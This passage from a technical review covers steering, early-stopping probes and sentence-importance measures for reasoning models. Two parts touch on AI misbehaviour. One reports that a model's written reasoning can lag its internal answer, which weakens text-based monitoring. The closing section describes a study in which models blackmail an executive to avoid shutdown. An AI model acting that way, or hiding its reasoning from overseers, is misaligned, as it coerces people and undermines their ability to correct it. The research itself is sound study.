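| SEAL | Distilled R1, 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 26% | 79.9% → 81.6% |
| SEAL | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 13% | 91.1% → 92.5% |
| Reflection Steering | Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | 21.8% | 95.1% → 94.9% |
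| Reflection Steering | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | 21.0% | 71.9% → 70.4% |
| Reflection Steering | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 6.6% | 93.6% → 93.2% |
| VERS | Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 45.8% | −0.82 points |
| VERS | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 31.3% | −3.05 points |

SEAL is the only one of these three that improved accuracy while saving tokens. Its best-known figure, much larger than those in the table, is the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rise from 67.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 with 30% fewer tokens. That test used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and can get stuck repeating itself. With ordinary sampling, the unsteered model already scored 79.9%, and SEAL added only 1.7 points. Most of the eleven-point gain therefore probably came from preventing repetition that sampling also prevents.

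Even the smaller gain may depend on the model. Vitenko tuned SEAL for Qwen3-1.7B and ran it on 400 MATH problems, where it saved 18.6% of tokens and lost 1.75 points of accuracy. VERS at half strength saved 29.8% and lost 1.62 points on the same problems. Hu and colleagues also re-ran two other steering methods, CREST and ReflCtrl, on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On MATH-500, CREST made traces 8% longer, while ReflCtrl saved 13.9% of tokens and lost one point. They used default settings for both methods, so tuning might have helped.

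There is fairly good evidence that Reflection Steering preserves accuracy in mathematics. The researchers fitted the direction on 150 of the MATH-500 problems, and on the other 350 it shortened reasoning by 23.4% with no loss of accuracy. They also fixed the method before testing it on 500 new problems, where it shortened reasoning by 21.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The margin of error was too wide to meet their standard of ruling out a loss of more than one point.

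### Making the shorter style permanent

Steering requires access to the activations every time the model runs. To avoid this, a developer can use steering once to generate short traces and then train the model on them. *S3-CoT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a length direction built from pairs of prompts that ask for long and short reasoning. They steered each model at several strengths on GSM8K, kept the traces that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. They started training on slightly shortened traces and gradually included shorter ones, because training on only the shortest lowered accuracy.

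A second version of the method doesn't need an answer key. It keeps a problem only if the model gives the same answer at every steering strength. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1, 5,655 of 6,838 problems passed this filter, and the model answered 99.9% of those correctly. The filter is much less useful for a weak model such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for which only 517 problems passed.

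Training with the answer key cut the distilled R1's average output on four mathematics benchmarks by 16%, from 6,564 to 5,487 tokens, while accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.3%. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model, output fell by 19% and accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 82.2% to 76.7%. Du and colleagues compared their model with a version of the distilled R1 trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for brevity. That version averaged 2,880 tokens at 80.9% accuracy, but they suspect that its training problems overlapped with the test problems. On medical questions, its output was still shorter than their own model's, with slightly lower accuracy.

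Fine-tuning on any set of short traces might make a model briefer, so Vitenko tested whether steering adds anything, using Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct traces the model had written without steering saved only 0.2% of tokens on 1,000 new MATH problems. Using the shortest correct traces written under VERS instead saved 33.2% and lost 0.85 points. On a harder set, it saved 28.7% and lost 1.44 points. At least in this comparison, the model learned something from the steered traces that it did not learn from the natural variation in the length of its own traces.

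Another option is to edit the weights directly. If a matrix $W$ writes a component's output into the residual stream, replacing it with $(I - d\,d^{\top})W$ prevents that component from writing anything along $d$, so no steering is needed afterwards. ThinkEdit (2025) edits a small share of the attention heads this way. Its aim is the opposite of SEAL's, since it removes a direction associated with overly short reasoning so that the model works longer on problems where it tends to stop too soon.

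### Steering for accuracy and exploration

As ThinkEdit illustrates, models sometimes need more reasoning. In *Don't Overthink It*, adding one set of vectors lengthened reasoning and improved performance, while subtracting them reduced both. Steering can also target the quality of reasoning, with its length changing as a result. The method in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) picks three confidence vectors from a sparse autoencoder and learns how to combine them during inference. On a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1, this raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points with 13.69% fewer tokens.

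*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces progress-guided steering, the most elaborate method of this kind. It addresses a side effect of training, which is that a reasoning model's repeated attempts at a problem tend to follow similar paths and fail in similar ways. The researchers ran each model on 200 mathematics problems and found the step boundaries where it was most uncertain how to begin the next step. At each boundary they sampled 32 possible next steps and used another language model to judge which made progress. They then subtracted the average activation of the unhelpful steps from that of each helpful step to get a set of directions, and grouped these by the state the model was in.

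When the model later reaches a boundary where it is uncertain, the method finds the group of states most similar to the current state and picks one of that group's directions at random, so that different attempts explore different paths. The method steers more strongly when the model is less certain.

| Qwen3-4B | One attempt, unsteered | One attempt, steered | Four attempts, unsteered | Four attempts, steered |
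| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 94.5% | 95.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.5% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |

The figures for four attempts count a problem as solved if any of the four is correct, so a user would still need a way to pick the right one. The gain on AIME 2025 is four more problems out of 30. Qwen3-14B also improved, from 70.6% to 74.6% with one attempt and from 78.6% to 84.4% with four, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Of the components that Zhang and colleagues removed, matching the direction to the model's current state contributed the most. A separate model judged the training examples, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge of what makes a step useful.

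The published formula for progress-guided steering adds a vector whose length is at most 1. At a similar depth in Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko measured activations with an average length of about 900, so unless the code rescales the vector, the steering changes each activation by about a tenth of a percent. By comparison, the smallest changes in the VERS experiments were a quarter as long as the activation. It is surprising that such a small change would produce gains of this size, and a replication by another group would be valuable.

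### Where steering breaks down

Too much steering can make a model ramble or repeat itself. Hu and colleagues edited single layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that the edit's effect had grown by the last layer for 43 of the 44 layers they tested. Edits at several layers can therefore add up to far more than the researcher intended. On MATH-500, removing 70% of the reflection component saved 29.6% of tokens. Removing all of it saved only 26.5%, lowered accuracy to 93.5%, and made about 1% of the answers loop. In the VERS experiments, adding a vector twice as long as the activation made Qwen3-235B-A22B hit the token limit on 39% of its attempts at competition problems. At normal strength, the 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese on 37% of its attempts.

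The right strength also varies from model to model. Vitenko carried the VERS direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to three larger ones, using linear maps fitted to each pair of models' activations on the same text. The direction cut token use by 30% to 35% on 400 MATH problems and lowered accuracy by less than a point, but the strength had to be set separately for each model. All four models belong to one family and share a tokenizer, and the larger ones already solved about 98% or more of the problems, so the test was a weak check on accuracy. Reflection Steering also needed a fresh calibration for each model, and it saved from 6.6% of tokens on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B to 26.4% with QwQ-32B. Apart from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, the models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and many have fewer than 10 billion. It is unknown whether the savings would hold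 for the strongest current models.

Steering's most serious weakness is on hard problems, where it saves fewer tokens and reduces accuracy more. In Vitenko's breakdown of the MATH-500 results by difficulty, VERS lost no accuracy at level 1, 2.0 points at level 4 and 8.2 points at level 5, the hardest level, where it also saved the fewest tokens. Using a larger model does not reliably avoid the loss. On 128 competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 7.0 points and saved 14% of tokens, while the 235-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 points and saved 23%.

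Suppressing only the checks that achieve nothing has proved difficult. In 1,000 traces from the smallest model, Vitenko found that 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while in 41% the answer was right before and after. But a direction built only from the redundant episodes was almost identical to one built from the useful ones (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). Vitenko also trained a probe that predicted when a useful check was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. Switching off the steering whenever the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random, and it reduced the saving from 29.5% to 20.1%. Useful checks are so rare that even a probe this good will mostly produce false alarms.

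## Probes that detect a settled answer and stop reasoning early

Cheng and colleagues' confidence steering pushes a model towards finishing sooner, whereas a probe can decide when to end the reasoning without otherwise changing it. To train a probe, researchers split finished traces into chunks and record the model's activations at the end of each. They label each chunk with either whether its answer is correct or the answer the model eventually gives, and the probe learns to predict that label. They also check that the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the chunks it scores at about 0.9 should turn out as predicted. When the model is running, the system reads the probe after each new chunk and ends the reasoning once the score passes a threshold.

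### Judging intermediate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict correctness. They started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the known solution. Chunks without an answer were merged into a neighbour that had one. The probe takes the last-layer activation $e_i$ at the chunk's final token and computes

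$$p_i = \sigma\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\right)$$

A linear probe, without the middle layer, was often enough. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.03. On AIME problems, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.76 and the gap grew to 0.28. Far fewer intermediate answers are right on AIME, so the probe was presumably overconfident there, and a threshold of 0.9 would no longer mean a 90% chance of being right.

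Without early stopping, the model scored 88.6% on MATH. With the probe's threshold set at 0.9, stopping early kept that accuracy and saved 19% of tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% and scored 88.2%. At 0.8, the probe scored 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a fixed rule that stopped every trace after the same number of chunks and used a similar number of tokens. So the probe detects more than how long the model has been working, although the fixed rule is a weak baseline because it treats easy and hard problems alike. The test also used completed traces in which Gemini had already located the answers, and a live system would have to find them itself.

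### Reading the answer before the text gives it

Zhang and colleagues mostly read activations at points where the model had just written an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to read the model's final choice from any point in the trace. They studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond.

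They used an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read. In its simplest form it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training sets $q$ and $W$. Averaged over positions in R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe predicted the final choice 88% of the time. A linear probe on single activations managed 32%, barely above chance, so the answer seems to be readable at particular tokens rather than at all of them.

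The researchers compared the probe with two other methods. In one, forced answering, they cut off the trace, made the model answer at once and read its probabilities for the four answer letters. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the option the reasoning model seemed likely to choose, or "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together. For R1, the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on GPQA was less closely tied to its text than R1's was. The monitor was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which explains some of its delay on MMLU,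 but it had the same instructions on GPQA.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in text after it is confident internally. This also matters for anyone who monitors a model by reading its text. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the first step. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe's top answer was initially the one for Python 2, and it changed when R1 mentioned the difference between versions in its reasoning.

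Some backtracking reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. These traces had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. According to the abstract, such changes occur almost exclusively where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but that overstates a roughly twofold difference. Individual changes of course also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

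A probe may also pick up an answer only because the model is about to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on synthetic puzzles by reading Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions and the probe could read the whole trace so far, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention. That setting is much closer to *Reasoning Theater*, so the objection probably doesn't overturn its MMLU result. The puzzle result is still a good reason to test stopping probes at points where the model is about to mention an answer it will later reject.

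### What the threshold changes

Boppana and colleagues also used their probe to stop R1 early. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

These figures can all be true because each threshold gives a different trade-off. With a lower threshold, the model usually stops reasoning earlier, which saves more tokens but means accepting less certain answers. The 80% saving on MMLU presumably comes from a threshold below 95%, and the 30% saving on GPQA from one above 80%. Even if a model keeps 97% of its accuracy, it can make noticeably more errors: a score of 90% would drop to 87.3%, which is about a quarter more wrong answers.

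In this experiment the probe's own choice counted as the answer, which works only when there is a fixed list of options. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoided this limitation by training probes to predict whether the model's current guess is final, whatever that guess is. They got the training labels by forcing the model to answer after every sentence, which would take far too much compute in normal use. On MATH-500, the median saving was 35% for GPT-OSS-20B, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. However, the Gemma probe stopped too early in 16% of traces and never stopped in 25% of those where it should have. The researchers excluded questions that the models could answer without reasoning, which would have inflated the savings.

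### Stopping on output confidence

Forced answering can also serve as a stopping rule that needs no activations. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which does this whenever the model writes a word like "Wait". The system replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer of $n$ tokens. Its confidence is the average probability of the most likely token at each position:

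$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p(v \mid \text{trace},\, a_{<t})$$

If $C$ is above a threshold, the system ends the reasoning. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and lets the model continue. On four sizes of distilled R1, DEER shortened traces by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the version published a year later, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) report that it shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% across 11 models and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 points.

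I don't expect the early accuracy gains to carry over to a well-configured model. In the 2025 experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68.4% on MATH-500 without DEER and used 2,188 tokens. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.8% with 5,445 tokens for the same model. A tight token limit could explain the difference, because a trace that hits the limit has no final answer. Stopping early would let the model answer some of those problems correctly.

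Output confidence can also be too high. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that this happens with Qwen3 models, so DEER adds a second condition for them. After the trial answer, the model must also end its reasoning on its own. On MATH-500, this condition alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer section after an end marker is inserted, and then write a second one. With DEER, this happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's responses on average, 16% of those from a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 and 1% of Qwen3-14B's. Increasing the distilled model's attention to the inserted marker shortened its answers on the affected MATH-500 problems from 1,678 tokens to 777. But accuracy on those 99 problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so some of the extra reasoning was useful.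 On the other 401 problems, accuracy rose by about three points.

### Making the check nearly free

Trial answers take time to write, so fewer tokens in the trace don't always mean a faster response. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay by building the check into speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model verifies them in parallel. The draft model already works from the large model's activations, so SpecExit only adds three outputs to its final layer, alongside the usual next-token prediction. These estimate confidence, progress through the necessary reasoning, and the number of reasoning tokens still needed. To make the training data, the researchers ended each trace after successive paragraphs until they found the shortest version that still gave the original answer. SpecExit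 smooths the three signals and stops at a paragraph break if confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3 and the estimate of remaining tokens is below 200. Stopping on confidence alone saved the most tokens but noticeably lowered accuracy on hard problems.

The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model, with running time relative to ordinary full reasoning.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Time | AIME accuracy | Tokens | Time |
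| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning | 95.3% | 1,414 | 1.00 | 86.7% | 19,577 | 1.00 |
| DEER | 94.3% | 960 | 1.48 | 70.0% | 17,838 | 0.90 |
| Speculative decoding alone | 94.8% | 1,408 | 0.90 | 80.0% | 19,792 | 0.77 |
| SpecExit | 93.8% | 649 | 0.49 | 90.0% | 17,769 | 0.85 |

On GSM8K, DEER cut tokens by a third but made the model slower, while SpecExit halved the running time. On AIME, SpecExit was slower than speculative decoding alone. SpecExit's headline figures, a 66% cut in length and a 2.5-fold speedup, match its results for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K. Its accuracy in that test was 75.3%, compared with 76.4% for full reasoning and 79.3% for speculative decoding alone.

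### Whether more reasoning is worth its cost

A confidence threshold only considers how good the current answer is. OS-Pruner, which Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) introduced in *OS-Pruner*, also considers how much further reasoning is likely to help. Like a probe, it uses activations, through a linear layer on the last hidden state and retrained copies of the model's last two layers. Its reward for stopping after step $i$ is

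$$r_i = A_i - \lambda L_i$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy of the answer at that point, $L_i$ is the number of tokens so far and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. The best policy stops when $A_i$ is at least the expected value of continuing, after paying for the extra tokens. With $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, for example, 1,000 tokens cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy. Suppose the current answer has a 30% chance of being right, and another 5,000 tokens would raise this to 32%. OS-Pruner should stop, because it would pay five points to gain two, whereas a probe with a threshold of 0.8 would let the model continue.

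Ehab and colleagues compared it with a correctness probe of the same architecture, and with FlashThink, in which a separate language model reads the text and judges whether the reasoning is sufficient. These are the results for the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1, at each method's best setting on a score that combines accuracy and length:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
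| Full reasoning | 88.7%, 1,219 tokens | 77.4%, 3,377 | 48.0%, 9,873 |
| Correctness probe | 87.5%, 724 | 76.9%, 2,247 | 47.9%, 9,846 |
| FlashThink | 87.6%, 528 | 76.5%, 2,027 | 45.3%, 8,602 |
| OS-Pruner | 88.0%, 496 | 78.1%, 1,325 | 47.1%, 9,190 |

Since the probe and OS-Pruner have the same architecture, the difference between them should come mostly from what each was trained to decide. The comparison only covers probe thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, though, and a lower one might have saved more tokens. With GPT-OSS-20B, OS-Pruner cut MATH-500 traces from 1,126 to 728 tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.4%.

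### When a probe is worth using

FlashThink saved more tokens than the correctness probe without using the reasoning model's activations, although it has to run a second model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) found that simple text features also predicted almost as well as a probe whether traces from two Qwen3 models ended in a correct answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier that used only eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The paper also examined failed traces in which one step had made recovery very unlikely. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe still gave 81% of these traces at least a 50% chance of success at the end of the trace. A stopping rule based on that probe would accept many of these wrong answers.

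Activations seem to have a larger advantage early on, when there is little text to analyze. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), output uncertainty and length predicted correctness after a few tokens with an AUROC of 0.59, and a probe scored more than 0.21 higher. Part of this advantage may come from the probe detecting which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times, finds that activations early in the reasoning add little across questions once question difficulty is known, though they still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

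The percentage savings are largest on easy questions. OS-Pruner removed 59% of the tokens on GSM8K and only 7% on AIME, though both amount to about 700 tokens per problem. A company that uses most of its compute on hard problems would therefore save little. For easy questions, it could turn reasoning off, but this lowers accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it reduced the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's output on GSM8K from 1,687 tokens to 268, and its accuracy from 92.3% to 87.6%. A probe is most useful when easy and hard questions arrive together, unsorted. Even then, it has to run with little compute, and someone has to check its calibration on the harder questions.

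## Measuring which reasoning steps change the answer

A stopping probe can find where a trace could have ended, but it can't identify which earlier steps produced the answer. Bogdan and colleagues tried to measure how much each sentence affects the answer. They ran the distilled 14-billion-parameter R1 ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and kept ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Because the model sometimes solved these problems and sometimes failed, a single sentence could change the answer. For each problem, they took one trace that reached the correct answer and one that did not.

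### From forced answers to counterfactual importance

In the oldest test, forced answering, the researcher makes the model answer immediately after each sentence of its reasoning, 100 times per sentence. If the answers differ from those forced just before the sentence, the sentence has high forced-answer importance. Computation sentences scored highest, as expected, because a model can rarely state a number before working it out. But forced answering gives a high score to the sentence that finishes a calculation and misses the importance of the one in which the model decided to do it.

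In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, counting the leading 6 as 0110 instead of 110. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 does not show the effect of this change in approach, because the model has not yet converted anything.

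Resampling importance avoids this by letting the model finish its reasoning. It compares the distribution of final answers in 100 continuations (rollouts) that keep the sentence $S_i$ with the distribution in 100 where the model writes another sentence $T_i$ in its place. The score is the difference between the two. But the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which makes the distributions look alike even when the sentence matters a lot. For example, one replacement for sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which also led to a correct answer.

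Counterfactual importance therefore counts only the replacements that differ in meaning. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in the dataset. The score is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

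where $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the model keeps the sentence and $A'_{S_i}$ the final answer when it writes another. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate.

Suppose that with the step, the model gives answer X in 90% of rollouts and Y in 10%, and that with a different step it splits 50/50. The importance is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

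If half of the resampled sentences had repeated the original idea, the comparison distribution without the filter would be 70/30, and the resampling importance would be only 0.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

If the model nearly always writes the same thing at some point, few replacements survive the filter, and with fewer than about ten the estimate becomes unreliable. The KL divergence also doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. A step that moved the model from 50/50 to 10/90 would also score 0.51, even if it made the correct answer less likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and add that the score can rise when probability merely moves from one irrelevant answer to another.

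### Plans and doubts matter more than arithmetic

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. About a third were computation and a fifth recalled facts, while planning and uncertainty management (which includes backtracking) made up about 15% each. Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval, so this measure did not reproduce the ranking from forced answering. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same ten problems, but that model also learned to reason from R1.

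The arithmetic is still necessary, but no single calculation can change the answer much. Once the model has chosen to convert a number to decimal, it will do the calculations in some form whichever sentence the researcher removes.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much each sentence changes the probability that a sentence with a given meaning appears later in the trace. In one trace, the model had to compare the number of 4s and 8s in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It miscounted the 4s by one and got a difference of 89 instead of 90. Its next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", made it 32 percentage points more likely to decide to go through the steps again. The trace still ended with a wrong answer, so a sentence can change much of the text that follows without correcting the result.

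### Receiver heads

Resampling uses only the model's text. To see whether important sentences also stand out inside the model, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each attention head's weights over pairs of sentences, then computed how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, excluding its near neighbours. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some concentrate it on a few sentences, often from much earlier in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and identified them by their kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate a distribution.

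The heads that stood out on one half of the problems tended to stand out on the other half too (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 heads with the most concentrated attention also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, so part of this overlap is common to attention in general.

Switching heads off gave some evidence that receiver heads matter more than other heads, but the difference was clear only when about a quarter of the model's heads were disabled. The intact model scored 64.1% on 32 problems. Disabling the 512 heads with the most concentrated attention, out of 1,920, cut accuracy to 27.7%, while disabling 512 mostly random heads from the same layers cut it to 37.3%. With 256 heads disabled, the scores were closer, at 48.8% and 52.7%. Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference in either group.

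It is less certain that training for reasoning creates these attention heads. In the Qwen model, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through them as in its base model, but the Llama model showed no such difference.

Receiver heads attend more to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences than to other kinds. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same method to a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and also finds many planning and self-reflective sentences among the most attended. But a sentence's score depends partly on its position. Later sentences share attention with more sentences, but they are also closer to the text that attends to them, and Bogdan and colleagues corrected for this only by leaving out each sentence's nearest neighbours.

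### Blocking attention, and whether the methods agree

Attention weights do not prove that one sentence influences another, so the researchers also block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and run the model over the rest of the existing trace. They compare its next-token probabilities with the normal ones, again by KL divergence, and average the logarithm of the result over each later sentence. This measures the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the base-16 trace, the strongest links ran from the sentence expressing doubt about the answer of 20 to the one that reached 19 instead, and from there to the one about why the two differed. However, the model is not trained with sentences blocked in this way, so it may behave oddly during the test.

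All three approaches agree more often than chance, but not closely:

| Pair of measures | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Resampling and blocked attention | 0.20 (0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart) |
| Resampling and receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Blocked attention and receiver heads | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlation between resampling and blocked attention substantial, given that the two measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. They call the correlation between resampling and receiver heads weak to moderate. Resampling and blocked attention correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but a rank correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Replacing resampling with receiver heads to save compute would produce a largely different list of sentences. The two measures disagree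 most clearly on self-checking, which receiver heads attend to strongly but which has low counterfactual importance, perhaps because later text often refers back to checks that only confirmed what the model already had.

### What resampling costs

An average trace in *Thought Anchors* would take about 14,400 rollouts and 30 million tokens, so all twenty traces would take around 600 million tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, because a trace twice as long has twice as many sentences to test and each continuation is also about twice as long. A 40,000-token trace would take around 2.7 billion tokens, and a larger model needs more computation per token. Du and colleagues used only 50 rollouts per step, but still ran their thinking-mode experiments on just a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and left out traces of more than 600 steps.

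Fewer rollouts also mean blurrier scores. For a conventional test with 80% power, the smallest change in the probability of an answer that $n$ rollouts on each side can detect is about

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the starting probability. In the worst case, $p = 0.5$, 50 rollouts can detect a change of 28 percentage points and 100 rollouts a change of 20. Detecting a change of 10 points takes 392.

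Du and colleagues get round this by assuming that the probability stays constant between occasional jumps, which lets them pool the rollouts from neighbouring steps. To test this, they split the rollouts for each step into two halves of 25. Of the influential steps that pooling found in one half, 97% to 99% were replicated in the other. When they compared each step only with the next, 10% to 36% were replicated, with the thinking model at the bottom of that range. Such noise has much less effect on averages over a whole type of sentence, like those in *Thought Anchors*. But a method that has to select individual steps to prune or reward could easily choose the wrong ones because of noise.

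### Cheaper measures

Much of the computation goes into generating new text, which several methods avoid. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them, AttriCoT, which deletes one step at a time and runs the model once over what remains. It records how much less likely each later step becomes, then fits a linear model to these changes. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 144 passes, plus one for each sentence of the question.

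To compare methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the steps each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the target step fell. On GSM8K, AttriCoT beat the better version of the blocked-attention method by 3% to 19% across four models. The test suits AttriCoT because it uses the same kind of deletion AttriCoT learns from. It also measures the probability of text the model has already written, and deleting a step can lower that probability without changing the final answer.

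Wei and colleagues tried a method that needs even less computation. It edits the attention weights in a single layer and passes the result through a shallow network. It was far less accurate than AttriCoT, and at best about as accurate as asking a language model to rank the steps.

Measures that need little compute can at least be applied to large models. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores the causal contribution of each reasoning step in eleven models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters. In Kimi-K2.6, over 30% of the steps on MATH problems had almost no effect on the model's prediction. Scalena and colleagues made models answer immediately after each step and found that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Like earlier forced-answering methods, this shows when an answer appears but not which decision made it likely.

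### When a deleted idea returns

Even full resampling can understate a step's importance if the model restates the idea later. *Thought Branches* deals with this by resampling again each time the idea comes back. The number of rounds an idea survives is its resilience. A stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, then uses only the rollouts in which the idea never reappears:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

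The researchers applied both scores to four models, including the full-size DeepSeek-R1-0528, in a fictional office scenario where the model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all sentence types looked about equally important. Under the stricter score, planning sentences stood out, while self-preservation statements had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003 nats) and disappeared after one to four rounds.

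The planning result is partly true by construction, because a rollout that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to drop the plan. The self-preservation result is more informative, because the model could leave out sentences about self-preservation entirely and still usually make the same choice.

The measured effect of a step also depends on how the researcher changes it. In the blackmail scenario, sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome, while sentences resampled from the model at that point had large effects. This matters for tests such as the one in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which replaces a step with a corrupted version and checks whether traces that had succeeded now fail. A model may detect that the new step does not belong and ignore it. The contrast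 was weaker in mathematics, where handwritten sentences were more likely than resampled ones to change the next few lines.
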